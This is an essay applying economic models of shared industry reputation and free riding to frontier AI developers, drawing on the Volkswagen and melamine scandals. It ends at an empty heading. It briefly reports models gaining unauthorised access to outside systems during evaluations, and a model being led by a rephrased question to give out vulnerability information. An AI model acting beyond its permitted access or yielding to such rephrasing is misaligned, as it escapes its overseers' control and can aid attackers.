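# Collective industry reputation and free riding among AI developers

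## How one firm's failure can cost the whole industry

Companies in the same industry share a reputation in addition to having their own. Customers, investors and lawmakers rarely know enough about every firm to judge it separately, so they judge the industry as a whole, and a failure at one company changes what they expect of the rest. Scholars have studied this effect in banking, oil, chemicals, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. It also matters to frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of them stand to lose if one causes a disaster, so they have a shared interest in keeping one another careful, but each also has an incentive to leave the expense to the others.

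### The terms

A collective reputation is what outsiders believe about a group of firms and apply to each member because they cannot fully tell the members apart. Tirole made a first attempt to model this formally in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*. In his model, outsiders see each member's record imperfectly, so they also use the group's past conduct to judge what to expect from that member. Hostility to AI in American politics seems to be an example of collective reputation. Gizmodo reported that politicians of both parties increasingly campaign against AI in general. It also relayed a report that Anthropic would name public antipathy as a key risk when it offered its shares for sale.

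A reputation commons is a collective reputation seen as a shared resource that any member can damage and no member owns. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the American chemical industry, Barnett and King compare it to a fishery. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in 1989, an executive at the rival company Amoco complained that "we were painted with the same brush as them". No commons exists where observers can judge a firm independently of its rivals. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, which draws on the case of European chlorine producers, describes industry reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good, one whose quality depends on the least careful contributor.

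Spillover is the loss that one firm's failure causes to firms that did nothing wrong. News of contaminated spinach, for example, hurt sales of all salad products, including those of growers with clean crops. A failure can also have a competition effect, in which rivals gain customers. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, cite research that found both effects in American brewing. When one state banned alcohol, breweries multiplied in neighboring states, but too many nearby bans reduced their number because the bans threatened the legitimacy of brewing itself.

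A firm free rides when it benefits from other firms' caution without taking the same care itself. New York's banks faced this problem in the nineteenth century when they pooled their reserves. Cautious banks earned nothing for contributing, while reckless ones could chase high returns and rely on the pool. In industry self-regulation, firms set and enforce their own rules through a common body, without being legally required to. American chemical firms began such a programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. They hoped it would improve the industry's reputation, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004).

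Regulatory threat is the prospect that government will impose harsher rules if the industry does not police itself. American nuclear operators face this threat, since a federal regulator can revoke their licences. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports the argument that a standing threat of more regulation sustains their self-regulation. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, effective programmes in general discipline their members through the threat of government rules or pressure from campaign groups, and they also need impartial checks.

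Yue and Ingram give three reasons why outsiders lump an industry's firms together. Firms in an industry use similar technology and practices, so a failure at one is real evidence about the others. Finding out which firms are sound takes more time or money than most outsiders will spend. And people give vivid disasters too much weight when they judge a group. Only the third reason is a mistake in reasoning. AI developers train broadly similar models by broadly similar methods, so someone who hears of a dangerous flaw in one model has some reason to suspect the rest.

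### Five developers and a precaution nobody buys

Suppose five developers each risk a scandal every year. Any of them can pay 10 to cut its own yearly risk by one percentage point. Outsiders cannot tell the five apart, so a scandal at one costs each of them 600, or 3,000 in total.

Paying would cost a developer 10 and save it only 6, which is one percent of 600, so none of the five pays. But each payment would save the industry as a whole 30, three times its cost. If all five paid, each would save 6 through its own precaution and 24 through the others', leaving it 20 better off after spending 10. Even an agreement to do this would be fragile, because a firm that quietly stopped paying while the other four continued would be 24 better off instead of 20.

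If outsiders can trace the scandal to its source, it still costs the industry 3,000, but the culprit bears 1,500 and the other four firms lose 375 each. A firm that pays the 10 now saves 15, so it will pay even without an agreement or a common body. It breaks even when the culprit bears 1,000, a third of the total. Traceable blame therefore strengthens each firm's own incentive to pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that private companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

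When blame can be traced to the firm responsible, each firm has more reason to be careful itself but less reason to make its rivals careful. If a rival's scandal makes each innocent firm lose 600, an innocent firm gains 6 a year from every rival it can make more careful. If the loss is 375, the gain falls to 3.75. If outsiders blamed only the culprit, the innocent firm would gain nothing from making rivals more careful, and if the culprit's customers then switched to it, it would benefit from the scandal.

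### Three audiences

Customers, investors and lawmakers can each punish a group of firms, but they may differ in how well they can tell the firms apart.

Customers know most about what they use every day. Trout argues that consumers can judge the ordinary quality of AI products fairly well, because benchmarks are widely available and reviewers document faults, but that a business deploying a model widely faces consequences that are hard to foresee. Neither consumers nor businesses have experience of a rare catastrophe. Some customers do distinguish sharply between developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after the two clashed over military use of Anthropic's AI system, Claude. That is close to a competition effect, though the cause was a dispute over terms of use, not a safety failure. Anthropic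 treated the damage as its own, warning in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" and of customers who might delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Behaving better than its rivals doesn't reliably protect a firm either. Protesters against sweatshops and poor working conditions targeted Nike and Starbucks, though the two companies' suppliers treated workers no worse than their competitors' suppliers did. Yue and Ingram note that activists may even prefer to target responsible firms, because those firms are more likely to give in.

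According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave investors over 90 pages of risk factors and disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the public got little comparable information about the risks it faces. Companies are liable for misstatements in these filings, so the filings are better evidence than a press release.

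Even so, the filings omit many risks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems. They were able to compare filings from before and after 1,901 incidents, half of which involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Coverage was 67% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 2% for harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes or the information people rely on. Investors may therefore learn almost nothing from the filings about which developer is likely to set off a public backlash, even if they learn a good deal about whose software breaks.

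Better information has not stopped investors from lowering their valuations of a whole industry after one firm's failure. Barnett and King cite a study of product recalls in which one drug company's recall lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rival firms by 1%. In the same study, General Motors lost more from a Ford or Chrysler recall than the company making the recall did. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) predicted a similar effect in AI, where any bad news in either Anthropic's or OpenAI's prospectus would immediately affect how investors valued the other. One possible explanation is that investors can tell the firms apart but expect that customers and lawmakers won't try to.

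Lawmakers sometimes cannot tell which firms caused a problem. The US government, for example, did not know which companies had contributed to the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the clean-up. Even when officials could distinguish between firms, they may apply one rule to the whole industry because it is easier to administer and leaves less room for corruption. A careful firm cannot escape that kind of rule by proving its care. Governments do sometimes single out individual AI developers. Fortune recounted that in June 2026, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, reportedly got Anthropic's Fable model to give out information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. They then reportedly took the finding to the White House, and an export control followed.

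### Responsible AI development as a collective action problem

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, explain why AI developers might end up like the five firms above. For them, responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security, studying its likely social effects, and being willing to delay or abandon it. All this takes money and time. If the first firm to market gains the most, a developer that cuts back on safety gains on its rivals, which then have reason to cut back too. Their relative positions end up much the same, but their products are riskier. This is a collective action problem because every firm would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge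 may not exist.

Their analysis uses a game between two firms. Write *a* for a firm's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it alone defects, and *d* when both defect. If it puts the probability of the other's cooperation at *p*, cooperating is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The following five factors favour cooperation, one for each term in the inequality. The figures below apply them to the five-developer example, with the other four firms treated as a single player. Each payoff is the change from the case in which nobody pays.

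| Factor | What it means | Blame shared equally | Culprit bears half |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (*p*) | Confidence that others will cooperate | any value | any value |
| Shared upside (*a*) | A high payoff when all take care | 20 | 20 |
| Low exposure (*b*) | Little loss for a firm that takes care alone | −4 | 5 |
| Low advantage (*c*) | Little gain for a firm that alone does not | 24 | 15 |
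| Shared downside (*d*) | A bad result when nobody takes care | 0 | 0 |

When all firms are blamed equally, paying for the precaution leaves a firm 4 worse off whatever the others do, so trust alone cannot sustain cooperation. A penalty can, if it is large enough to make paying the better choice. For example, if a common body fined any member 5 for skipping the precaution, a firm that skipped it while the others paid would get 19 instead of 24, less than the 20 it would get by paying. Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings help for a similar reason, since a firm that cheats now can expect retaliation later.

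Askell and colleagues list loss of reputation for a company and "burdensome regulation of the industry" among the costs of unsafe products, but they don't discuss a reputation that the whole industry shares. In their scheme, it would be a form of shared downside. Suppose each of the five developers has a 5% yearly chance of a scandal when careless. If all five are careless and a scandal costs only the firm responsible 600, each firm loses an average of 30 a year. If every scandal costs every firm 600, each loses an average of 150. A firm that takes care alone spends 10 on it and still loses an average of 144 a year, mostly because of other firms' scandals. Shared downside therefore gives firms a strong reason to want an agreement, but little reason to take care before the others do.

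Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds a version of this reasoning in Anthropic's prospectus. On this reading, the company would accept outside evaluators unilaterally, but other measures to slow frontier AI development had to cover the whole industry. Trout applies the idea of shared reputation to AI directly and warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979. A developer that cut corners would keep the savings, while its competitors would bear most of the reputational damage. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and proposes compulsory insurance as the remedy. He also concedes that no such accident has happened in AI, so the case rests on analogy with other industries.

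### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that firms that see their losses coming from one another's mistakes will create a body to inspect, punish and expel members. The New York Clearing House Association, a club of Manhattan banks founded in 1853, was such a body. Depositors could not judge a bank's health, so one failure could start runs on sound banks. The association required weekly reports, could audit a member's books at any time, and in a panic lent members certificates they could use in place of cash. Yue and Ingram report that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56%, after adjusting for the kind of bank that joined, and that failures fell among Manhattan's commercial banks generally. The banks were filling a gap the government had left, not trying to head off regulation. It helped that the association had 50 to 60 members in one city who were used to working together, and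 that it could withhold emergency credit from any that misbehaved. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, but modern antitrust law limits how far competitors may discipline each other. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, as at most an early form of such a body.

The other prediction is that shared exposure leads firms to free ride and blame each other. After investigators found a sweatshop at El Monte in 1995, some Californian clothing firms tried to form an alliance against such practices, but failed because competitors suspected a commercial trick. When a common body does form, the worst performers have the most to gain by joining, since membership disguises them and a reputation can improve without any change in conduct. Blaming a rival may take even less effort. In the five-developer example, an innocent firm saves 600 if it makes a public statement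 that persuades outsiders to hold only the culprit responsible. The first prediction implies that developers will open themselves to inspection by their rivals or a common body and accept penalties from it, while the second implies that they will sign promises that nobody checks and, after an accident, explain why their own models are different.

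## Economic models of shared reputation

The example of the five developers assumed that a scandal at one firm costs every firm 600. Economists have also modelled what leads to such a loss: how outsiders form a belief about a group, how long the belief lasts, and how it affects each member's incentives. Some models predict that firms will neglect a shared reputation, while others predict that sharing one can make firms take more care than they would alone. The predictions differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about how much outsiders know about each firm and whether the group can expel members.

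### How a bad reputation outlasts the people who earned it

In Tirole's model, the members of a group, such as officials or contractors, each meet a new trading partner every year. The partner offers either a valuable job or a lesser one, in which cheating would do less damage. The member then decides whether to cheat. Some members never cheat, some always do, and the rest, the opportunists, cheat when it benefits them. Each year some members leave and newcomers replace them.

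The partner does not know which sort of member she faces. If he has cheated before, she may not have heard about it, so a clean record can belong to an honest person or to a cheat who got away with it. She also doesn't know how long he has been in the group. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how many undetected cheats the group contains, which she has to estimate from the group's past conduct. But Tirole notes that if partners saw nothing of individual conduct, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

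Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of members never cheat, 10% always cheat and 60% are opportunists, and that one member in ten leaves each year. If a member has cheated before, a partner has a 50% chance of knowing it. She offers the valuable job only if she is at least 80% sure the member will act honestly.

If the opportunists behave, 94% of the members with clean records will be honest, so partners trust a clean record and members have something to lose. In the simplest version, where the chance of exposure doesn't grow with the number of offences, an opportunist stays honest if

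*G* < *xδ*(*B* − *b*).

Here *G* is the gain from cheating once, *x* is the chance that a later partner knows about it, *B* − *b* is how much more the valuable job is worth to him than the lesser one, and *δ* is what a unit of next year's income is worth to him today. With *G* = 3, *x* = 0.5, *B* − *b* = 10 and *δ* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 4, which is more than *G*, so he is better off being honest.

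If the opportunists all cheat, only 44% of the members with clean records will be honest. Partners then offer everyone the lesser job, so a clean record brings no advantage and the opportunists have no reason to keep one. Both states sustain themselves, even though the people and the temptations are the same in each.

A single bad year can permanently move the group from the good state to the bad one. Suppose the gain from cheating rises sharply for one year, every opportunist cheats, and the gain then returns to normal. The opportunists who cheated carry on, because their past cheating may be discovered whatever they do next, and cheating again would not reduce partners' trust in them any further. Newcomers have never cheated, but partners cannot tell them from older members. Even if every newcomer stayed honest, a clean record would not be 80% reliable again until the tenth year. An honest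 newcomer would forgo 3 a year for nine years before anyone trusted him, so he cheats too. The next year's newcomers face at least as much suspicion and do the same. Tirole describes these newcomers as suffering from the "original sin" of their elders.

A short crackdown fails for the same reason. Newcomers keep their records clean while it lasts, but when it ends partners still distrust them, and they start to cheat. In this example even a four-year crackdown would fail. But a group can rebuild its reputation under some conditions, which the version of the paper that Tirole published in 1996 also derives.

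*The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) models a group whose cost of good conduct rises and falls at random. Under some added assumptions, these changes leave only one possible outcome for any given cost and reputation, instead of two self-fulfilling states. History still matters, because a group with a good reputation can keep behaving well when the cost rises, while a group with a bad one may need a very large fall in the cost before its members make an effort. Levin gives the example of a malpractice lawsuit, which hurts a doctor more if people believe that only the most careless doctors are sued.

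Tirole also considers buyers who know nothing about individuals. Someone buying a car doesn't know who assembled it and can judge only the manufacturer. The workers' incentive must then come from the manufacturer, which can fire those it catches doing bad work. If the firm has a good reputation, their jobs are worth keeping, so they take care. Jobs at a firm with a bad reputation are worth less, so the threat of dismissal is weaker and the bad work continues. If a trade body relied on expulsion in the same way, the threat would be weakest when the industry's reputation was poor.

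### More firms, less quality

Tirole's model doesn't depend on the size of the group. Size is the main concern of Winfree and McCluskey (2005), in *Collective Reputation and Quality*, who study foods that many growers sell under one regional name. They assume *N* identical firms, with none entering or leaving. Each sells one unit per period at a price *p*(*R*) that depends on the shared reputation *R*, and pays a cost *c*(*q*) for quality *q*. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy and cannot trace it to a firm afterwards. They learn only the average, with a delay, so reputation drifts towards average quality at a speed *g*:

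d*R*/d*t* = *g*(average quality − *R*).

The simplest rule for a firm's choice follows in three steps. Suppose one firm raises its quality slightly for a short time while its rivals carry on as before. The average rises by only 1/*N* as much, so reputation gains *g*/*N* for each unit of extra quality per unit of time. That gain fades at rate *g* as buyers' newer experiences replace it, and the firm discounts future income at rate *r*, so each unit of reputation is worth *p*′(*R*)/(*r* + *g*) to the firm in total. The firm stops improving when a little more quality costs as much as it brings in:

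*c*′(*q*) = *g p*′(*R*) / (*N*(*r* + *g*)).

Suppose the price equals the reputation and quality costs *q*²/2, so that the marginal cost is *q*. With *r* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.4, a single firm chooses a quality of 0.8, while each of five firms chooses 0.16. As in the five-developer example, each firm pays the full cost of its quality but keeps only a fifth of the benefit.

Once reputation has settled, each of the five firms earns about 0.15 per period at a quality of 0.16, but would earn 0.48 if all five produced at a quality of 0.8. Winfree and McCluskey therefore favour an enforced minimum quality standard. Without enforcement, the standard would not last, because a firm that dropped back to 0.16 while the others stayed at 0.8 would eventually earn 0.66, while each of the other four would earn only 0.35.

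The rule that Winfree and McCluskey publish for the industry as a whole is milder:

*c*′(*q*) = *g p*′(*R*) / (*g* + *rN*).

The published rule gives the same 0.8 for one firm but 0.44 for five. This is because each firm expects every rival to match a rise in reputation with an equal rise in quality, which makes the firm's own effort more effective. Winfree and McCluskey infer this response from the equality of quality and reputation once the industry has settled. The inference is doubtful, because two quantities can be equal at a resting point without moving together away from it. When they analyse a firm that cheats on an agreement, they take its rivals' quality as fixed and arrive at the *N*(*r* + *g*) form. That form is also self-consistent in this example, because if four firms hold their quality at 0.16 whatever happens to reputation, the fifth does best by doing the same.

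Quality falls as firms are added under either rule, but whether faster learning would raise it depends on the rule. If buyers learned ten times as fast (*g* = 4), five firms would choose a quality of 0.89 under the published rule and 0.20 under the simple one. The simple rule seems safer to use unless firms watch the industry's reputation and respond to it.

Winfree and McCluskey apply their model to Washington State's apples. Growers there earned more for colour, shape and size, which shoppers can see, but not for taste. An earlier study of sales from 1996 to 1999 found that the apples' reputation was still good but declining. The industry persuaded the state legislature to restrict sales of the previous year's fruit after 1 October, since old apples sold as fresh would disappoint buyers. A packing house sued to overturn the law and won in September 2002. The case fits the model, but it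 is weak evidence that having more growers lowers quality, because a grading system that ignored taste could have done so even with far fewer growers.

Firms that cannot agree on a standard might threaten to lower their own quality whenever the shared reputation drops. This can keep everyone at 0.8 if a firm would gain less from cheating than it would lose from the punishment. But carrying out the threat damages the punishing firms' own reputation, and the damage lingers after they return to good quality, whereas a price war ends when prices recover. A rival may therefore doubt that they would do it. Winfree and McCluskey also expect the threat to work poorly among many growers, for the same reason that large cartels tend to collapse.

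### When a shared name makes firms take more care

Many independent producers share the names Champagne, Roquefort and Parma ham, and buyers pay extra for products that carry them. This would be hard to explain if sharing a name always lowered quality. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Collective Brands* that a small producer may have too short a record to build a reputation alone. Buyers who have seen only one or two of its products cannot tell skill from luck, so the producer gains little by investing in quality. Buyers can learn more from a shared name because it covers more products.

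In their model, only some firms can achieve high quality, and each must decide whether to invest before it learns whether it is one of them. Buyers later see either one past result for each firm or the combined results of all the firms that share a name. Suppose half the firms are capable and a good product is worth 100 to its buyer. A capable firm that invests makes a good product 99% of the time, and any other firm does so 30% of the time. The paper's formulas then give the following limits on what a firm will pay to invest.

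| Firms sharing the name | Limit if nobody checks members | Limit if the group expels capable firms that did not invest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 21 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 10 | 1 | 34 |

With expulsion, a larger group always gives firms a stronger incentive to invest. Without it, two firms do slightly better together than apart, because investment makes failure so unlikely that one bad product seriously damages their shared name. With five or ten firms, one bad product changes buyers' opinion too little to deter a free rider. A single company that owned all five products would pay up to 45 for each, since it would bear the damage to all of them. Fishman and colleagues prove more generally that bigger groups do better with expulsion, and that without it pooling helps only if investment matters enough to quality and the group isn't too large.

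In the Italian wine industry, a shared brand's reputation rises with the number of bottles it sells and falls with the number of producers that use it. In a laboratory experiment, more sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when they knew only the record of the seller they bought from. Average quality fell when the experimenters added sellers.

These benefits depend on the assumption that capable firms can recognise one another and share a name only with other capable firms. The VDP, an association of German winemakers with stricter standards than the law requires, is roughly such a group. But when the public lumps a whole industry together, the group includes every firm, good or bad, and nobody has chosen the members.

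Sharing a reputation can also strengthen firms' incentives to invest in quality. *The benefit of collective reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2019) compares two long-lived firms that sell under one brand with the same firms under separate brands. The common brand encourages free riding in the long run, but it also weakens the short-run temptation to stop investing and rely on an existing good reputation. Which effect is larger depends on what buyers already believe and the kind of evidence they receive. *Collective Brand Reputation* (Nocke and Strausz, 2023) considers products whose quality depends on both a central company and local operators, as in franchising. Combining evidence from many markets helps discourage the central company from letting quality slip but lets local operators free ride, so there is a best size for the brand.

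### One standard for unequal producers

Professional groups often complain that a less careful group in the same line of work is damaging their reputation. In nineteenth-century Germany, Hermann Schulze-Delitzsch led a group of mostly urban credit cooperatives (small member-owned banks), while Friedrich Wilhelm Raiffeisen led a mostly rural group. Schulze-Delitzsch's group argued that the public saw all credit cooperatives as alike, so bad news about Raiffeisen's could hurt its own. It campaigned for compulsory audits, and a law of 1889 required one every two years. Even then, each group kept complaining that the other's standards were too low.

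Evans and Guinnane (2005), in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation*, ask when such complaints make sense. Their model has two groups of small producers, whose costs of providing high quality may differ between groups. Customers buy twice, each time from a producer they meet at random. They can see which group the producer belongs to but not how good the service will be. An auditor enforces a level of quality for each group but cannot publicly commit to it in advance, so customers believe in a high standard only if the auditor has an incentive to maintain it.

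If the groups' costs are unrelated and each has its own auditor, customers learn nothing about one group from the other's bad service, and no spillover occurs. A group that still demands regulation of its rivals may simply want less competition. If both groups face the same unknown cost, bad service from one is evidence about the other, but this spillover need not lower quality. In one of the two possible outcomes with some high-quality service, quality is as good as without spillover, and profits are higher.

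Putting both groups under a single auditor can raise quality, because a customer who had good service from either group will then pay full price at both. For example, suppose good service is worth 10 to a customer, serving a customer costs a producer 2 for the first three-quarters of its possible customers and nothing after that, and income in the next period is worth 90% as much as income now. Each group's cost of high quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 18. With separate auditors, a group provides high quality only if its cost is 9 or less, which happens half the time. With a common auditor, both groups provide it if their average cost is 16.2 or less, which happens 98% of the time.

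This works only if customers believe that the auditor will hold both groups to the same standard. Evans and Guinnane find that, for customers to believe this, the groups' costs must not differ too much. If high quality cost one group 20 and the other 5, the auditor would do better by letting the first group's quality slip, and customers would expect that. The cost of serving an extra customer must also fall as a producer serves more of them. Good service in one group then sends customers to the other, which makes good service there more profitable too. If that cost is constant, the auditor gains nothing by matching the two standards, so a promise to match them isn't credible.

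When a common standard is possible, the group for which quality is more expensive gains more from it, at least if every cost within a group's range is equally likely. A very small group gains more than a large one, because on its own it has too few returning customers for quality to be profitable. It still earns less than the large group under the common standard, because the auditor sets that standard mostly to suit the large group's costs.

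### When the least careful firm sets everyone's reputation

In Winfree and McCluskey's model, reputation depends on the firms' average quality, so one careful firm can partly make up for a careless one. It cannot do so when reputation is a weak-link good, because the worst firm then determines the reputation of the whole group. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* examines European chlorine companies that acted together to restore their reputation after accusations that they were unsafe.

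The firms' incentives change if reputation in the apple growers' example depends on the minimum quality instead of the average. When five identical firms all produce the same quality, none gains by raising its own, because the other four would keep the reputation where it is. A firm that lowers its quality now reduces the reputation by the full amount instead of a fifth of it, so it doesn't gain either if the common quality is at or below 0.8. Any common level from 0 to 0.8 can therefore last. Free riding no longer keeps the firms from reaching 0.8, and they mainly need confidence that everyone else will choose it too.

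That confidence disappears if one firm finds quality harder to achieve. If quality costs one of the five firms twice as much as it costs the others, that firm will choose a quality no higher than 0.4, and the other four will lower theirs to match. Each of the four would earn 0.10 more per period, once reputation had adjusted, if the weak firm rose to 0.6, so they would gain by helping it with money or expertise. A minimum standard would also raise the weak firm's quality, if they could enforce it.

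The weak-link model of reputation fits some risks better than others. If four firms each have a 1% yearly chance of disaster and a fifth has a 10% chance, the industry's risk is about 13.5%. Eliminating the risk at all four careful firms would only lower that to 10%, so the careless firm matters most. If all five have a 2% chance, no firm is the weak link and a precaution at any firm helps about as much as at any other, so the averaging model is the better approximation.

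### Which assumptions hold for frontier AI

There are far fewer frontier AI developers than apple growers in Washington State. This should make free riding less severe, since each developer receives a larger share of the benefit its care brings to the industry, and should make threats of retaliation more believable. But Winfree and McCluskey's model has no new entrants, and a new developer could benefit from a reputation for care that it did nothing to build.

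The assumption that buyers cannot trace quality to a firm clearly fails for AI, because models carry their developers' names. AI buyers are closer to the partners in Tirole's model, who know something about each individual but not everything. The rule for *N* firms extends to this case. If a share *s* of the price depends on a firm's own record and the rest on the industry's, each firm chooses the quality a single firm would choose multiplied by *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*. With *s* at one half, each of five firms chooses a quality of 0.48, three times as high as when buyers cannot tell them apart. The true share has to be measured, and it may differ between customers and lawmakers.

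The model is harder to apply to rare disasters. With *g* = 0.4, buyers take two and a half years on average to learn about a change in quality. Customers probably notice everyday faults in an AI model much sooner, but the precautions that prevent a catastrophe might go unnoticed for decades. If the average delay were fifty years (*g* = 0.02), a single firm would choose a quality of only 0.17, and five firms sharing a reputation would choose 0.03. If buyers could trace every product to its developer, the five would still choose only 0.17. Slow learning would then reduce quality more than shared reputation does, and merging all the developers into one company would not fix that. Even the single firm chooses the quality that maximizes its own profits, ignoring any harm to people who never bought the product.

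A smooth drift also poorly describes how opinion moves after a catastrophe. Tirole's single bad year is closer, but his newcomers inherit suspicion because partners cannot tell how long they have been in the group. The public can see that an AI developer is new, but may still distrust it if they think the danger lies in a technology that all developers share. This is closer to Evans and Guinnane's case of two groups with the same underlying costs.

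AI developers probably meet Evans and Guinnane's requirement that a company's cost per customer fall as it gains customers, since they spend heavily on training a model before it serves anyone. It is less clear whether developers are similar enough for a common standard. A company that has little money or is far behind may find the same precaution much more burdensome than the market leader does.

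The benefits of pooling reputations that Fishman and colleagues find are the hardest for AI developers to obtain. They are largest when a group can stop a careless firm from using its name, but no association can stop the public from thinking of a company as an AI company. Developers could create a narrower name, such as a safety certificate, and withdraw it from firms that fail an inspection. The threat of withdrawal would matter only if customers or governments treated developers without the certificate differently.

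## The Volkswagen and Chinese milk scandals: what innocent rivals lost

In these models, how much care firms take depends on how much one firm's scandal damages the others. Economists have measured that damage in two real scandals, one over German cars and the other over Chinese milk. Both broke suddenly, and in both cases economists could compare the tainted group with similar products outside it.

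### German carmakers after Volkswagen

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 500,000 diesel cars with software that hid their true emissions during tests. Volkswagen admitted it two days later. The agency had not accused BMW or Mercedes-Benz, but they too had used the idea of "German engineering" to sell cars to Americans.

*Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) compared the US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, a small-car brand with the same owner as Mercedes, with those of non-German makes. Before the scandal, sales growth in the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, growth at the three German makes fell by about nine percentage points relative to the non-German makes. Comparing changes in the two groups removes the effect of anything that hit all carmakers equally, such as a weaker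 economy.

The nine points are a net figure. Some people who gave up on Volkswagen presumably bought a BMW instead, which would hide part of the effect of lost trust. To separate the two effects, Bachmann and colleagues estimated how much buyers valued a car's features, and let the value of a diesel engine, a Volkswagen badge and a German origin change after the scandal. They then simulated 2016 sales with each change removed. A 2019 version of the study gives these results for the three innocent makes.

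| Cause | Vehicles sold in 2016 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers leaving Volkswagen | +398,032 | +$22.0 billion |
| Buyers avoiding diesel | −30,609 | −$0.7 billion |
| Lost trust in German cars | −472,084 | −$26.5 billion |
| Total | −104,661 | −$5.2 billion |

The three innocent makes lost far more from the decline in trust than their net loss shows, because gaining Volkswagen's former customers offset most of the damage. If the decline in trust had been a quarter smaller, they would have gained slightly overall.

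The separate estimates are probably too large, since the estimated gain from Volkswagen equals about 30% of the roughly 1.3 million vehicles that all German makes sold in the United States in 2014. If the model overstates how many buyers switched, it must also overstate the loss of trust that offset those purchases. The model also attributes to the scandal any decline in German cars' appeal between 2014 and 2016 that earlier trends don't explain. The 2023 version estimates a spillover equal to 34.6% of the innocent makes' annual sales, and an average drop of $2,057 in the value buyers placed on one of their vehicles. The nine-point slowdown is safer to rely on because it needs fewer assumptions. The monthly data end in August 2016, so they show a loss lasting about a year but not when it ended.

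Several findings suggest that the cause was lost trust. Bachmann and colleagues found that sales of the innocent makes slowed even when they excluded diesels from the analysis. Twitter users' opinions of these makes worsened, and newspapers suddenly mentioned "German engineering" much more often. Americans searched online for Volkswagen far more than usual but didn't search more for the other German makes, so they don't seem to have been investigating whether BMW had cheated too.

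Bachmann and colleagues argue that American buyers had no technical or economic reason to suspect the others. That was probably true given what buyers knew at the time, but Mercedes-Benz is a poor example of an innocent firm. In 2020 its owner, Daimler, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions.

Investors reacted within days. Bachmann and colleagues predicted each carmaker's share price from its usual relationship with the whole market, then measured how far the actual price fell short. By 22 September the shortfall was 7.2% for BMW and 11.4% for Daimler. Shares in German carmakers other than Volkswagen did about 6% worse than shares in non-German ones. But share prices reflect worldwide business, so some of the fall may have come from fear of stricter diesel rules in Europe.

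### Chinese dairy exporters after the melamine scandal

In 2008 Chinese inspectors found infant formula containing melamine, an industrial chemical that makes milk seem richer in protein. Sanlu was the first company involved, but inspectors soon found melamine at 22 of the 109 companies they tested. More than 50,000 children went to hospital. A vice president of Yili, one of the 22, told Reuters that "the contamination was our management problem" and that the company should not blame farmers or the country, according to Claims Journal (2008).

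Bai, Gazze and Wang (2019), in *Collective Reputation in Trade*, matched the inspectors' lists with customs records of what each Chinese firm exported from 2000 to 2013. Most dairy exporters had never been inspected. For these firms, the study compared exports of product types in which inspectors had found melamine at other firms with exports of other dairy products. Contaminated firms lost 84% of their export revenue, after allowing for the industry trend. Firms with no known contamination lost about 54%, which is 64% as much.

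The 54% estimate is imprecise, with a statistical margin of error from about 20% to 73%. In most years, most of the firms exported none of a given product, and the formula Bai and colleagues used to include those zeros makes the percentages sensitive to the units of measurement. The comparison could also understate the loss, because foreign buyers may have avoided every kind of Chinese dairy product. When Bai and colleagues compared dairy with other export industries instead, dairy exports without known contamination fell by 50% to 73%.

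These losses, estimated as averages for 2009 to 2013, lasted much longer than the period the Volkswagen study covered. China's total dairy exports fell until 2010 and then settled at about their level of 2004 to 2006.

Import bans could also explain the loss. About twenty governments, counting the European Union as one, banned Chinese dairy products, and their markets had taken 36% of China's dairy exports before the scandal. The bans were a spillover too, since they applied to innocent exporters as well as guilty ones, but they don't show what customers thought. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without those destinations, and the estimated loss rose from 54% to about 60%. Adjusting for changes in each firm's foreign markets lowered the estimate to about 40%. Customers themselves seem to have turned away, although the size of the loss depends on what the analysis holds constant.

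With a spillover of 64%, the five developers would not buy their precaution. If a scandal still cost the industry 3,000 and each innocent firm lost 64% as much as the culprit, the culprit would lose about 843, less than the 1,000 at which the precaution pays for itself.

### What made the spillover larger or smaller

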